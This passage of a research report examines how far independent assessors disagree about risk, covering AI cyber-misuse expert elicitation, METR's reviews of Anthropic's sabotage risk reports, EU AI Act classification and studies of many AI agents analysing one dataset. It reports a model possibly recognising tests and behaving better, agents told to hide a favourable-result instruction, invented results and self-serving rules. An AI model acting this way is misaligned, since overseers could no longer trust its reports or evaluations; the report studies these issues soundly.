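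| Stage | Optimist | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 20% | 36% | 63% |
| It builds working malware | 15% | 27% | 47% |
| It gets the malware into the company's network | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| It does serious damage before anyone stops it | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| **All four** | **1 in 6,700** | **1 in 630** | **1 in 66** |

At each stage, the pessimist's figure is about 3.16 times the optimist's. Over four stages, the gap multiplies to a factor of about 100 (3.16⁴). If the threshold for extra safeguards were a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, two of the three assessors would see a need for them, but the optimist would not.

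The gap is this large because the same assessor is more pessimistic at every stage. If the assessors' leanings varied independently from stage to stage, their differences would partly cancel out, and a typical gap would be about tenfold (3.16²). Real assessors probably fall between these two cases. Someone who thinks criminals are competent is likely to think so at several stages, but may have an unusual view about one of them.

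Disagreements about the number of attempts and the damage from each success multiply the gap further.

### Experts who estimated the same probability

The best evidence on a single stage comes from a two-hour workshop. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in developing and deploying malware against a large company. The experts started from 25% for a group without AI. They then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench and, for each one, estimated the chance of success if it were the hardest puzzle the group's AI model could solve.

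The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Both groups got the same information but discussed it separately, so they worked much like two small independent teams. The table shows their estimates for a puzzle that took the fastest human team 42 minutes.

| Group | First estimates | Estimates after discussion | Average after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
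| A | 35%, 40%, 42%, 55% | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 41.5% |
| B | 25.1%, 27%, 30% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 27.7% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages shrank only from about 16 points to 14.

The groups' averages differ by a factor of 1.5, much less than the factor of three in the invented example. But AI assessments are usually meant to estimate how much risk the model adds. Group A thought the model added 16.5 percentage points to the 25% baseline, and group B thought it added 2.7, a sixfold difference. If each group made the same estimate for each of four such stages, group A would conclude that AI made a successful attack 7.6 times as likely, while group B would conclude that it made one 1.5 times as likely.

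The groups disagreed about how attacks work. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals would know how to use such a model well.

Some of the variation came from the question, which left the experts asking how strong the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues dropped two other experts who had misread the question. The sixfold difference is only a rough guide to how much two careful teams would disagree, because it comes from seven experts with 15 minutes per puzzle. All the experts had the same baseline, which probably made their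 estimates more alike than those of independent teams, who would have to choose their own.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covered a whole chain from attacker to damage. Nine experts estimated the factors in a ransomware attack, where criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized business and demand payment. The experts then discussed their estimates and revised them.

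They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may again be partly because a probability can't go above 1. They also disagreed more about quantities as the imagined model became more capable. So for the most capable models, much of the disagreement may be about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, which a hacking test doesn't measure.

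The experts did not reliably give wider error ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, though they had some reason to. For each expert, the researchers calculated how closely the width of the range followed this distance, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with an average of 0.38. A client who hired only one of these experts could not tell from a narrow range whether the others would agree.

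The researchers combined the estimates by running simulations, and in each run they used one expert's estimates for all the factors. This kept a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together. Mixing experts within a run would have let high and low estimates cancel out, making the range of possible risks look narrower.

### Ratings of the same system

Few studies measure how well people agree on the risk of a particular AI system, and those that do are small. In one of the closest, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used fixed snapshots of the systems to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 of 30 controls and were one level apart on 11 more. Cohen's kappa, with partial credit for close scores, was 0.58, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

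Most of the disagreements were about controls that were documented but left no other evidence. For example, a project might describe a scan for security flaws without showing that the scan blocks unsafe code. One assessor might give credit for the description, while the other would want proof.

Agreement within one level is not very reassuring, because a scale with four levels leaves little room for larger disagreements. These ratings also cover only the protections. Two people who agree that a control deserves a 2 may still disagree about how many attacks it would stop.

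In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. Their ranks were within one step of each other for 74.7% of the skills. Neither study had the assessors estimate the chance or size of any harm.

### Same conclusion, different reasons

Anthropic reported in 2025 on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that its developer did not intend. METR (2025), an outside organisation, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But METR thought the model could in theory be doing harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, which slightly reduced its confidence. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and with one by its own staff, though it didn't endorse every concern. It published the report without waiting for full agreement.

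In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR worried that the model might recognise when someone was testing it and behave better than usual. It had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Some of METR's confidence came from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

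The two organisations disagreed more about the risk of Opus 4.6 leading to a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had judged this risk to be very low, partly because of a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

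The two organisations agreed on the conclusion all three times, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. A company has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, and at that point METR would have been less confident about sabotage and might have rejected the conclusion about research. The words "very low" also leave room for disagreement, since they could mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another.

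METR also started with Anthropic's own assessment. For the March review, Anthropic provided the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to the full text of METR (2026). This access helps a reviewer find weak steps in an argument, but the result can't show what METR would have concluded without seeing Anthropic's reasoning. All three reviews also involve the same developer and reviewer, so other pairs might disagree more or less.

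### One system, several legal classes

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make a different kind of risk judgement, which is to decide which legal class their system belongs to. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that EU lawmakers and the European Commission defined these classes by assessing risk in the abstract. Two people can therefore agree on a system's class without agreeing on how much harm it is likely to do.

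In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems under the EU AI Act. All five classified a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk. The other system predicts facts about a patient's body from medical scans. Three experts considered it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts gave the same definite answer.

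The researchers chose the scan tool because its risk class was open to dispute, so a split this wide is probably not typical. But the experts had already seen that a piece of software classed both systems as high-risk, which may have made them agree more. None of the experts was giving a legal opinion.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covered a much larger sample of 628 German AI startups. Five language models voted on the risk class of each product, and two human reviewers then checked the result. The reviewers still couldn't classify 69 startups (11%), because information was missing or the class depended on how a customer would use the product.

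For the other 559, the language models' vote matched the final human decision 89.6% of the time. Most of the mismatches were startups that only the models classed as high-risk. The models put 197 startups (35%) in that class, while the humans put 142 (25%) there. A regulator that planned its staffing from the models' answers would expect almost 40% more high-risk startups than the humans found. Because the reviewers checked the models' answers instead of classifying the products from scratch, 89.6% probably overstates how often the two would agree if they worked independently.

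The same technology can belong in different risk classes depending on how it is used. Software that predicts when a machine will break down may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which can count as critical infrastructure. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Two assessors who assume different customers could therefore classify the same product differently and both be correct.

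Small differences in a tool's wording, or a change in the model it runs on, can also change how a system is classified. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that help companies work out which rules apply to them. One treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another asked specifically about its use by law enforcement in public places, which is closer to the Act. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

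People also misread the questions. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online tool to classify AI systems. In sessions the researchers observed, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and EU machinery law define differently. In the later, unobserved round, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions.

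Better guidance could remove some of these differences. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for comment as a draft until July 2026, include practical examples. But examples won't help when nobody knows how customers will use a product.

### What months of discussion changed

People disagree even more about the risk from AI as a whole. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and generalist forecasters discussed and estimated several risks to humanity. The two groups still disagreed widely, so in April and May 2023 the institute organised a follow-up to find out why.

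The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people with opposing views worked together. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, and neither group moved substantially towards the other.

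The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement was therefore about things they did not expect to learn in the next few years.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So part of the dispute was about how soon things could go wrong. But the longer-term question also covered more kinds of bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, so the longer period may not explain all of the extra agreement.

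These figures are a poor guide to how far two teams would disagree about one AI model. The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, and a forecast for all AI until 2100 depends on systems that nobody has built yet. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. The study is better evidence that discussion doesn't always reduce disagreement. In the finance study, feedback roughly halved the spread between teams, but those teams could check their calculations against shared data, and forecasters have no such data for the rest of the century.

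### Facts, models of harm and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that someone could find out. The German reviewers couldn't classify an AI agent that scans the news because its description didn't make clear whether it writes new text or only finds articles. Asking the company would have settled this. The number of criminal groups that attempt a certain kind of attack is also a fact, but it is much harder to establish.

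Other disagreements are about models of harm. The two groups of cybersecurity experts considered the same puzzle but disagreed about what it implied for real attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that more puzzles of the same kind would not help. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a realistic task with and without AI, would test the disputed step more directly. METR and Anthropic similarly disagreed about how much they could infer from the survey answers about the model's ability to automate research.

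Disagreements about values would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and another causes small accidents that kill ten people every year. The expected number of deaths is ten a year for both. An assessor who thinks one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents would want stricter limits on the first system, and no test result could prove them wrong.

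It can be hard to tell from ratings why assessors disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one mental health expert gave a 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries to 96% of the chatbot replies that another expert gave a 4. The stricter expert may have expected the replies to do more harm, or may have been less willing to accept the same amount of harm. More evidence about what happens to patients could change that expert's mind only in the first case.

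## Can AI agents stand in for many human teams?

Measuring the spread between human teams directly takes a lot of work. The finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years. An AI agent can now read a dataset, write the code and report an estimate in about an hour, for a few dollars. If agents disagreed in the same way as human teams, an assessor could use them to measure the spread in a day or two.

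### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets, each with a precise question. The first was the football data from the red-card study. The second came from METR's randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and the agents had to test whether the help made tasks take longer. The third was a series of American election surveys, and the agents had to test whether watching TV news brings people's policy views closer to their stated ideology.

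The researchers used four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Chinese Qwen family, and five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for the most favourable analysis it could defend, and the stronger one also told it not to mention this instruction in its report.

Agents often reached opposite verdicts. On the election surveys, even the analyses that passed a quality check produced estimates ranging from negative to positive effects. Agents given the strongest instruction to find support declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as true or false made only a modest difference. The choice of model also shifted the verdicts, mostly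 on the football and programming data.

An AI auditor checked the full record of each run for faults such as invented results, which had turned up in pilot runs, and passed 67% of the analyses. It rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% with the neutral one. Rejecting these runs reduced the effect of the prompt but didn't remove it. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models and had the lowest rejection rate (18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the others). Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have been lenient towards analyses like its own.

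### A finance study with 150 agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, followed the design of the human finance study but used 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of human teams. The agents analyzed different data, ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and only one of the six questions, on market efficiency, was the same. The size of the spread in their results therefore can't be compared directly with the human teams'.

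The range covered by the middle half of the agents' estimates varied by question, from 0.4 to 10.7 percentage points a year, and was widest for trading volume. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found that it grew by about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so almost all the disagreement came from one ambiguous word in the question.

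The agents then revised their work after written comments from two AI reviewers. Although 42% of them changed a measure, the spread of estimates hardly changed, because about as many estimates moved away from the middle as towards it. Next, the agents saw the five reports with the highest ratings. The spread fell by 98% on one question and 80% on another, but it grew on two and stayed the same for volume. The top reports had used different measures of volume, and most agents switched from one measure to the other. Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding.

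### AI runs on the human teams' own task

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) make the most direct comparison with people in *AI “Errors”*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions and questions as the 164 human teams and ran it 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of them. The researchers ran the code and sent back any error messages.

The table shows how widely the estimates varied, in percentage points a year.

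| Feature of the market | Middle half, humans | Middle half, AI | Middle 80%, humans | Middle 80%, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realised bid-ask spread, all orders | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Realised bid-ask spread, client orders | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of client orders placed at the market price | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
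| Clients' gross trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates are generally less dispersed than human ones. The middle 80% of AI estimates was narrower on five of the six questions, but the middle half was narrower on only three. The AI figure ranged from about a tenth to five times the human figure, so no single correction factor could convert one into the other.

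Nearly every AI run found that the clients' share of volume fell by 3.7% a year, but one human team in ten found almost no fall, or a rise. Someone who used only the AI runs would have missed this disagreement.

The share of client orders placed at the market price shows the opposite problem. At least one AI run in ten reported that this share rose by about 120% a year or more, but a share can't more than double every year for 17 years. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the answers from the main choices in each run's code, every result was between −1.1% and −0.1%. So those choices don't explain the absurd figures, which may come from coding mistakes. The model revised its code only if the code crashed or left out a result, so an absurd answer didn't lead to a revision. Human teams also reported some absurd figures, but on this question they did so far less often than the AI runs.

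### Shared blind spots

The AI runs often produced closer results because they made the same choices. GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight line to the data, almost never used daily figures and rarely removed outliers. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents also fitted a trend line. None averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next, which 58% of the human finance teams had done. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged them to fit a trend line.

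This narrowness is partly a strength, since averaging percentage changes had produced many of the human teams' most extreme results. Menkveld (2026) concedes in *AI "Errors"* that treating the human results as the gold standard is debatable. But a prediction of how far human teams will differ has to account for their poor methods too.

Agents running on different models tend to choose different methods. Of the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% used one standard statistic to measure market efficiency, while all the agents on Claude Opus 4.6 used another. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex. All but one measured volume in shares, so the middle half of their volume estimates spanned 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The measured spread therefore depended heavily on which provider's model the researchers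 used. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis with models from at least two providers. This would reveal differences between the models, but not mistakes they share.

Agents running on the same model can share an error that is larger than their disagreement. *Machine Spirits* (2026) had such agents predict prices in a simulated market and compared the error in their average prediction with the scatter around that average. For four of the five models that produced price bubbles, the error in the average tended to be larger than the scatter.

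Agents don't always try a narrower range of methods than people do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration data and compared them with 20 of the human teams. Codex's methods were about as varied as the humans', and Claude Code's were more varied. But the agents also made different choices from the humans. In its main analysis, Claude Code usually put the number of immigrants and the yearly inflow in the same model, which none of the 342 human models did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with one or two of each agent's 20 runs.

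### Steering the verdict without changing the numbers

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to try alternative defensible analyses and pick the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3. When the agents were told only that they believed the hypothesis, their verdicts changed little.

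Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to runs that never stated what would count as support, but runs that did state a rule shifted too. Eight of the 20 steered runs stated one, and at least six of those eight found support. Without steering, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Some steered runs chose an easier rule or stretched the one they had, so requiring a rule may not be enough to prevent the shift if the agent can write the rule itself.

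An auditor who checked only the calculations would have missed most of this. A company that wants a reassuring answer can also easily get one by running a hundred agents and publishing the most favorable result.

### The multiverse method

A single team can also look for disagreement by running a multiverse analysis that covers every defensible combination of choices. The multiverse analysis in the finance study covered only those that other teams had picked.

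Suppose a team makes 200 harmful requests to a model, and 20 of the runs crash. Three judge models read the other 180 transcripts and find that the model helped in 54, 72 and 90 of them. The team can leave out the crashed runs or count them as refusals. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 results:

| Crashed runs | Strict judge | Middle judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Counted as refusals | 27% | 36% | 45% |

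If the threshold were 38%, three of the six combinations would put the model over it. Adding a choice with two options would double the combinations to 12. For the question about market efficiency, Huang and colleagues count seven choices, which give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 combinations.

Three out of six doesn't mean half of all teams would find the model over the threshold, because most teams might prefer the same judge. The team will also miss options it doesn't think of, just as most teams at the ammonia store would probably have missed the pipe that was used only five hours a year.

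Agents make the method affordable. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the options, a second rejects the indefensible ones, a third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 each. The checks caught five faults serious enough to make results untrustworthy.

The list of options still depends on which model writes it. When a model from another company repeated the work on the same ten papers, it reached the same overall verdict on six. When both models proposed the same option, they gave it the same rating 66% of the time. For one paper, 10% of the combinations supported the published conclusion in the original analysis and 46% in the repeat, because the second model did not propose adjusting for a pre-existing trend. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers hundreds of papers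 but analyses each only once, with a single agent rating the options, so it can't show how often such differences occur.

### What a test against human teams would have to show

Before assessors rely on agents to estimate how much human teams disagree, someone should give agents and human teams the same AI assessment tasks and record the agents' results before the human results come in. The agents would have to disagree most on the tasks where people disagree most, and by a similar amount. Few human results should fall outside the agents' range. The same choices should cause the disagreement in both groups, since two groups could disagree equally for unrelated reasons. These conditions should hold for models from several developers, and on data the models could not have seen in training.

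The finance comparison partly meets the first requirement. Ranking the six questions by the width of the middle half gives a correlation of 0.66 between the human and AI rankings, but with only six questions this could easily be chance. The widths themselves clearly don't match. GPT-5.2 might also have seen the human study in training, although it couldn't complete passages from it.

A proper test of whether AI agents can stand in for human teams would need a fair number of people. If ten human teams did one task and their results followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Several tasks with ten teams each would be a reasonable start, and the result could save the cost of recruiting teams for many later assessments.

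### Where agents could help an AI assessment now

Reanalysing test logs is the most plausible use of agents, because a log is a fixed dataset like the ones in these experiments. Agents could recalculate a score with different rules for crashed runs, repeated attempts and error bars. If sound analyses put the model on both sides of a threshold, the verdict depends on the choice of analysis. Human teams might still disagree even if the agents all agree, because the agents may share a habit in how they analyse data. Of the datasets in these experiments, the one from METR's programming trial is the closest to an AI assessment, and it is also the one where the prompt shifted verdicts most. The assessor should therefore use neutral prompts and keep every run.

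Rescoring transcripts is similarly practical. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) applied three standards to the same 150 sessions of AI systems doing finance work. A simulated user was satisfied with 35 sessions, 17 were successes under a language model's set of checks, and none passed all the checks. The ranking also changed. Google's Gemini agent tied for first place on user satisfaction, with 10 successes in 30 sessions, but had none under the language model's checks, while Codex had eight. Human raters would still need to mark a sample, because several judge models can all be too lenient.

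None of these experiments tested choosing threat models, which is a different kind of task. An agent would have to decide who might attack, by what route and with what result, with no dataset to check its answer against. Human cybersecurity experts disagreed about these same questions. Agents with similar training might all list the same well-known attacks, and an auditor running on a similar model might not notice what was missing. For now, an assessor could use agents to suggest attack routes that a human team has overlooked, but shouldn't treat agreement among agents as evidence that independent human teams would choose the same threats.

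## What makes teams agree more, and does agreement make them right?

Teams' results differ because of mistakes, unclear questions and real differences of judgement. A remedy for one may not help with the others, and some remedies make teams agree more without making their results more accurate.

### Mistakes and unclear questions

Sharing code and logs mainly removes mistakes, as it did for the school maths problems in the institutes' 2024 pilot. It does little to increase agreement when two teams have good reasons to write different prompts. Sharing takes little effort, but each team should record its own result first, because a team that reads another's code early may copy its choices.

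Unclear questions need better definitions. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, distinguish ambiguity, which people can remove by agreeing on what words mean, from uncertainty, which only observation removes. They advise analysts to keep clarifying until removing the remaining ambiguity isn't worth the effort. For example, "Could this model help a beginner write malware?" is much more ambiguous than "What share of people with no security training would produce a program that passes this test after eight hours with the model?" Two teams may still give very different answers to the second question, but they will be disagreeing about the same thing.

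Organisers can also give every team the same inputs, such as the length of a pipe or the number of attackers. This removes differences over facts that can be looked up. But if an input is a guess, every team will rely on it, whether or not it is right.

### Tighter guidance

Written guidance is supposed to make analysts' judgements differ less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested this more directly than anyone else. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, count about fifty methods worldwide for estimating human error. They say the uncertainty in older methods' results is sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable. According to Cooper and Franklin's *Applying HRA to FLEX* (2020), the commissioners asked for a single method, or for guidance on which one to use when. The staff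 responded with IDHEAS, a new family of methods intended partly to reduce the variation between analysts.

With the first version of IDHEAS, a team maps the tasks a crew must complete and picks from 15 ways the crew can fail. It then answers yes-or-no questions about the conditions, and each set of answers leads to a fixed probability. *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) reports preliminary results from five teams. Four had taken a two-day course, and the study's organisers made up the fifth. For three of the five actions, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about ten. They differed by a factor of about 100 for isolating a burst tube with no complications, and about 1,000 for lowering the reactor's pressure after a small leak.

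The burst tube and one other action, starting emergency cooling despite a misleading gauge, were taken from the earlier American simulator study, so estimates made before and after the new guidance can be roughly compared. In that study, the highest and lowest estimates from nine teams differed by a factor of about 1,000 on the burst tube and typically 10 to 30 on the other actions. With only five teams, those factors would have been about 220 and 6 to 14, if the logs of the estimates follow a bell curve. The new guidance may have helped somewhat with the burst tube, but it made no visible difference to emergency cooling.

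A comparison within the test is less flattering. Before the organisers calculated the probabilities, each team wrote down the figure it expected. For the burst tube, these expectations were within a factor of ten of each other, so the method's own figures were further apart than the teams' intuitions. (The teams had already analysed the accident with the new guidance by then, so the expectations weren't a pure "before".)

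In the emergency cooling estimates, for example, all five teams identified the same main way the crew could fail, but they chose among three neighbouring branches of the decision tree, and that alone changed the probability about tenfold. More generally, the guidance had split one large judgement into several small ones, each with a fixed penalty, and the teams disagreed about whether a workload was high or low and whether a procedure was simple or complex.

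The paperwork did make disagreements easier to trace. For example, Liao and colleagues could see from one team's paperwork that its estimate was high because the team had counted the same missing signal twice. However, most teams needed about 38 hours per action to complete the paperwork.

Cooper and Franklin tested a shorter version of IDHEAS and held nearly everything else constant. The tasks mostly involved portable generators and pumps that American plants keep for emergencies. The analysts received detailed accounts of each accident, and most had visited plants to see the equipment. They then spent two and a half days together at a workshop with the method's developer present. They only had to turn a shared description into entries in a software tool. The table shows the range of their estimates, with ratios calculated from the published figures.

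| Task | Analysts | Lowest and highest chance of failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a long power loss, with a clear one-hour rule | 5 | 0.0011–0.141 | 128 |
| Same, with a vaguer rule and longer-lasting batteries | 5 | 0.0011–0.030 | 27 |
| Same, when it is also less obvious that power won't return | 4 | 0.016–0.102 | 6 |
| Switch off equipment to save the batteries | 5 | 0.0020–0.0060 | 3 |
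| Move a portable generator into place | 5 | 0.0010–0.0030 | 3 |
| Connect and start that generator | 5 | 0.0010–0.012 | 12 |
| Vent the reactor containment | 3 | 0.0021–0.027 | 13 |
| Recognise the need for a portable pump | 5 | 0.0017–0.016 | 9 |
| Connect and start generators already in place | 5 | 0.0011–0.025 | 23 |

Cooper and Franklin describe the estimates as generally within a factor of ten, with a few outliers. This slightly overstates the agreement, since only four of the nine ranges are that narrow. The estimates are still closer together than most results from the human-error studies, and the analysts nearly agreed on simple physical tasks.

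The analysts disagreed most about the task with the clearest rule. Four assumed that operators would follow the rule, but the fifth thought they would keep trying to restore power and might wait too long. A shared description of the plant could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about how people behave.

### Blind and open rounds

Disagreement can be measured by having teams assess the risks without seeing each other's answers, before an open discussion reduces it. If teams talk first, nobody can find out how far apart they would have been. At the workshop, the organisers encouraged analysts who wanted to change their entries to keep the originals on record and explain them.

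Discussion can remove all three kinds of difference, but only some of this is useful. A team should change its answer if it learns that it misread the question, but if it does so because it is outnumbered, it reduces the spread without adding information. In the cybersecurity workshop, members agreed more within their discussion groups, while the two groups stayed almost as far apart as before. If the workshop had held only one group, the growing agreement would have looked like progress.

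As a simple safeguard, organisers can require teams to give a reason for every change. They can then separately count the changes that came from a corrected mistake, a clarified question or a new argument. Changes made only because of other teams' numbers should not count as evidence of agreement.

### Cooke's classical model

When experts still disagree, someone has to combine their answers. The easy choice is to weight them equally. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

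In the procedure Cooke and Goossens describe in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, experts answer the questions that matter and also some "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the organisers do or soon will. For each seed question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

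The calibration score measures how well the true values fit those proportions. If a share sᵢ of the N true values falls in bin i, where the expert's own probabilities imply a share pᵢ, the misfit is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability of a misfit at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each question, the analyst picks a scale somewhat wider than all the answers and spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. If bin i holds probability pᵢ and takes up a share wᵢ of the scale, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ), averaged over the questions.

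Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows a typical answer from each expert and, for simplicity, uses that answer's information score as the expert's average.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
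| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.116 | 0.025 |
| Weight | 52% | 39% | 8% |

For expert B, the misfit is 20 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 0.667) ≈ 6.2, and a misfit that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, so B's information score is about five times as high. But A's calibration score is almost seven times B's, so A gets more weight than B, while expert C, who sounds the most certain, gets very little.

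The classical model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose weighted combination has the highest product of calibration and information. If that excludes C, A's weight becomes 57% and B's 43%. Suppose A, B and C put the chance that an AI model causes serious harm at 30%, 5% and 1%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 12%, while the classical model's weights give 19%.

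The combination is an average of the experts' probabilities. Many people instead average their 5% values and, separately, their 95% values. If one expert is confident the value is between 10 and 20 and another that it is between 80 and 90, this produces a range from 45 to 55, which neither of them believes. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 studies, ranges averaged this way fitted the true values badly enough to fail a standard statistical test.

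Weighting doesn't make the experts agree. Cooke and Goossens say agreement can't be the goal, because experts come to agree through science itself. The aim is for everyone to accept a procedure before they know its result. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show what was wrong with the procedure.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

The weights will look good on the seed questions used to set them, so they need to be tested on other questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this problem and also asked whether the scoring encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Experts are usually consulted because the answers that matter are unavailable, so researchers have to hold back some seed questions to test the weights on.

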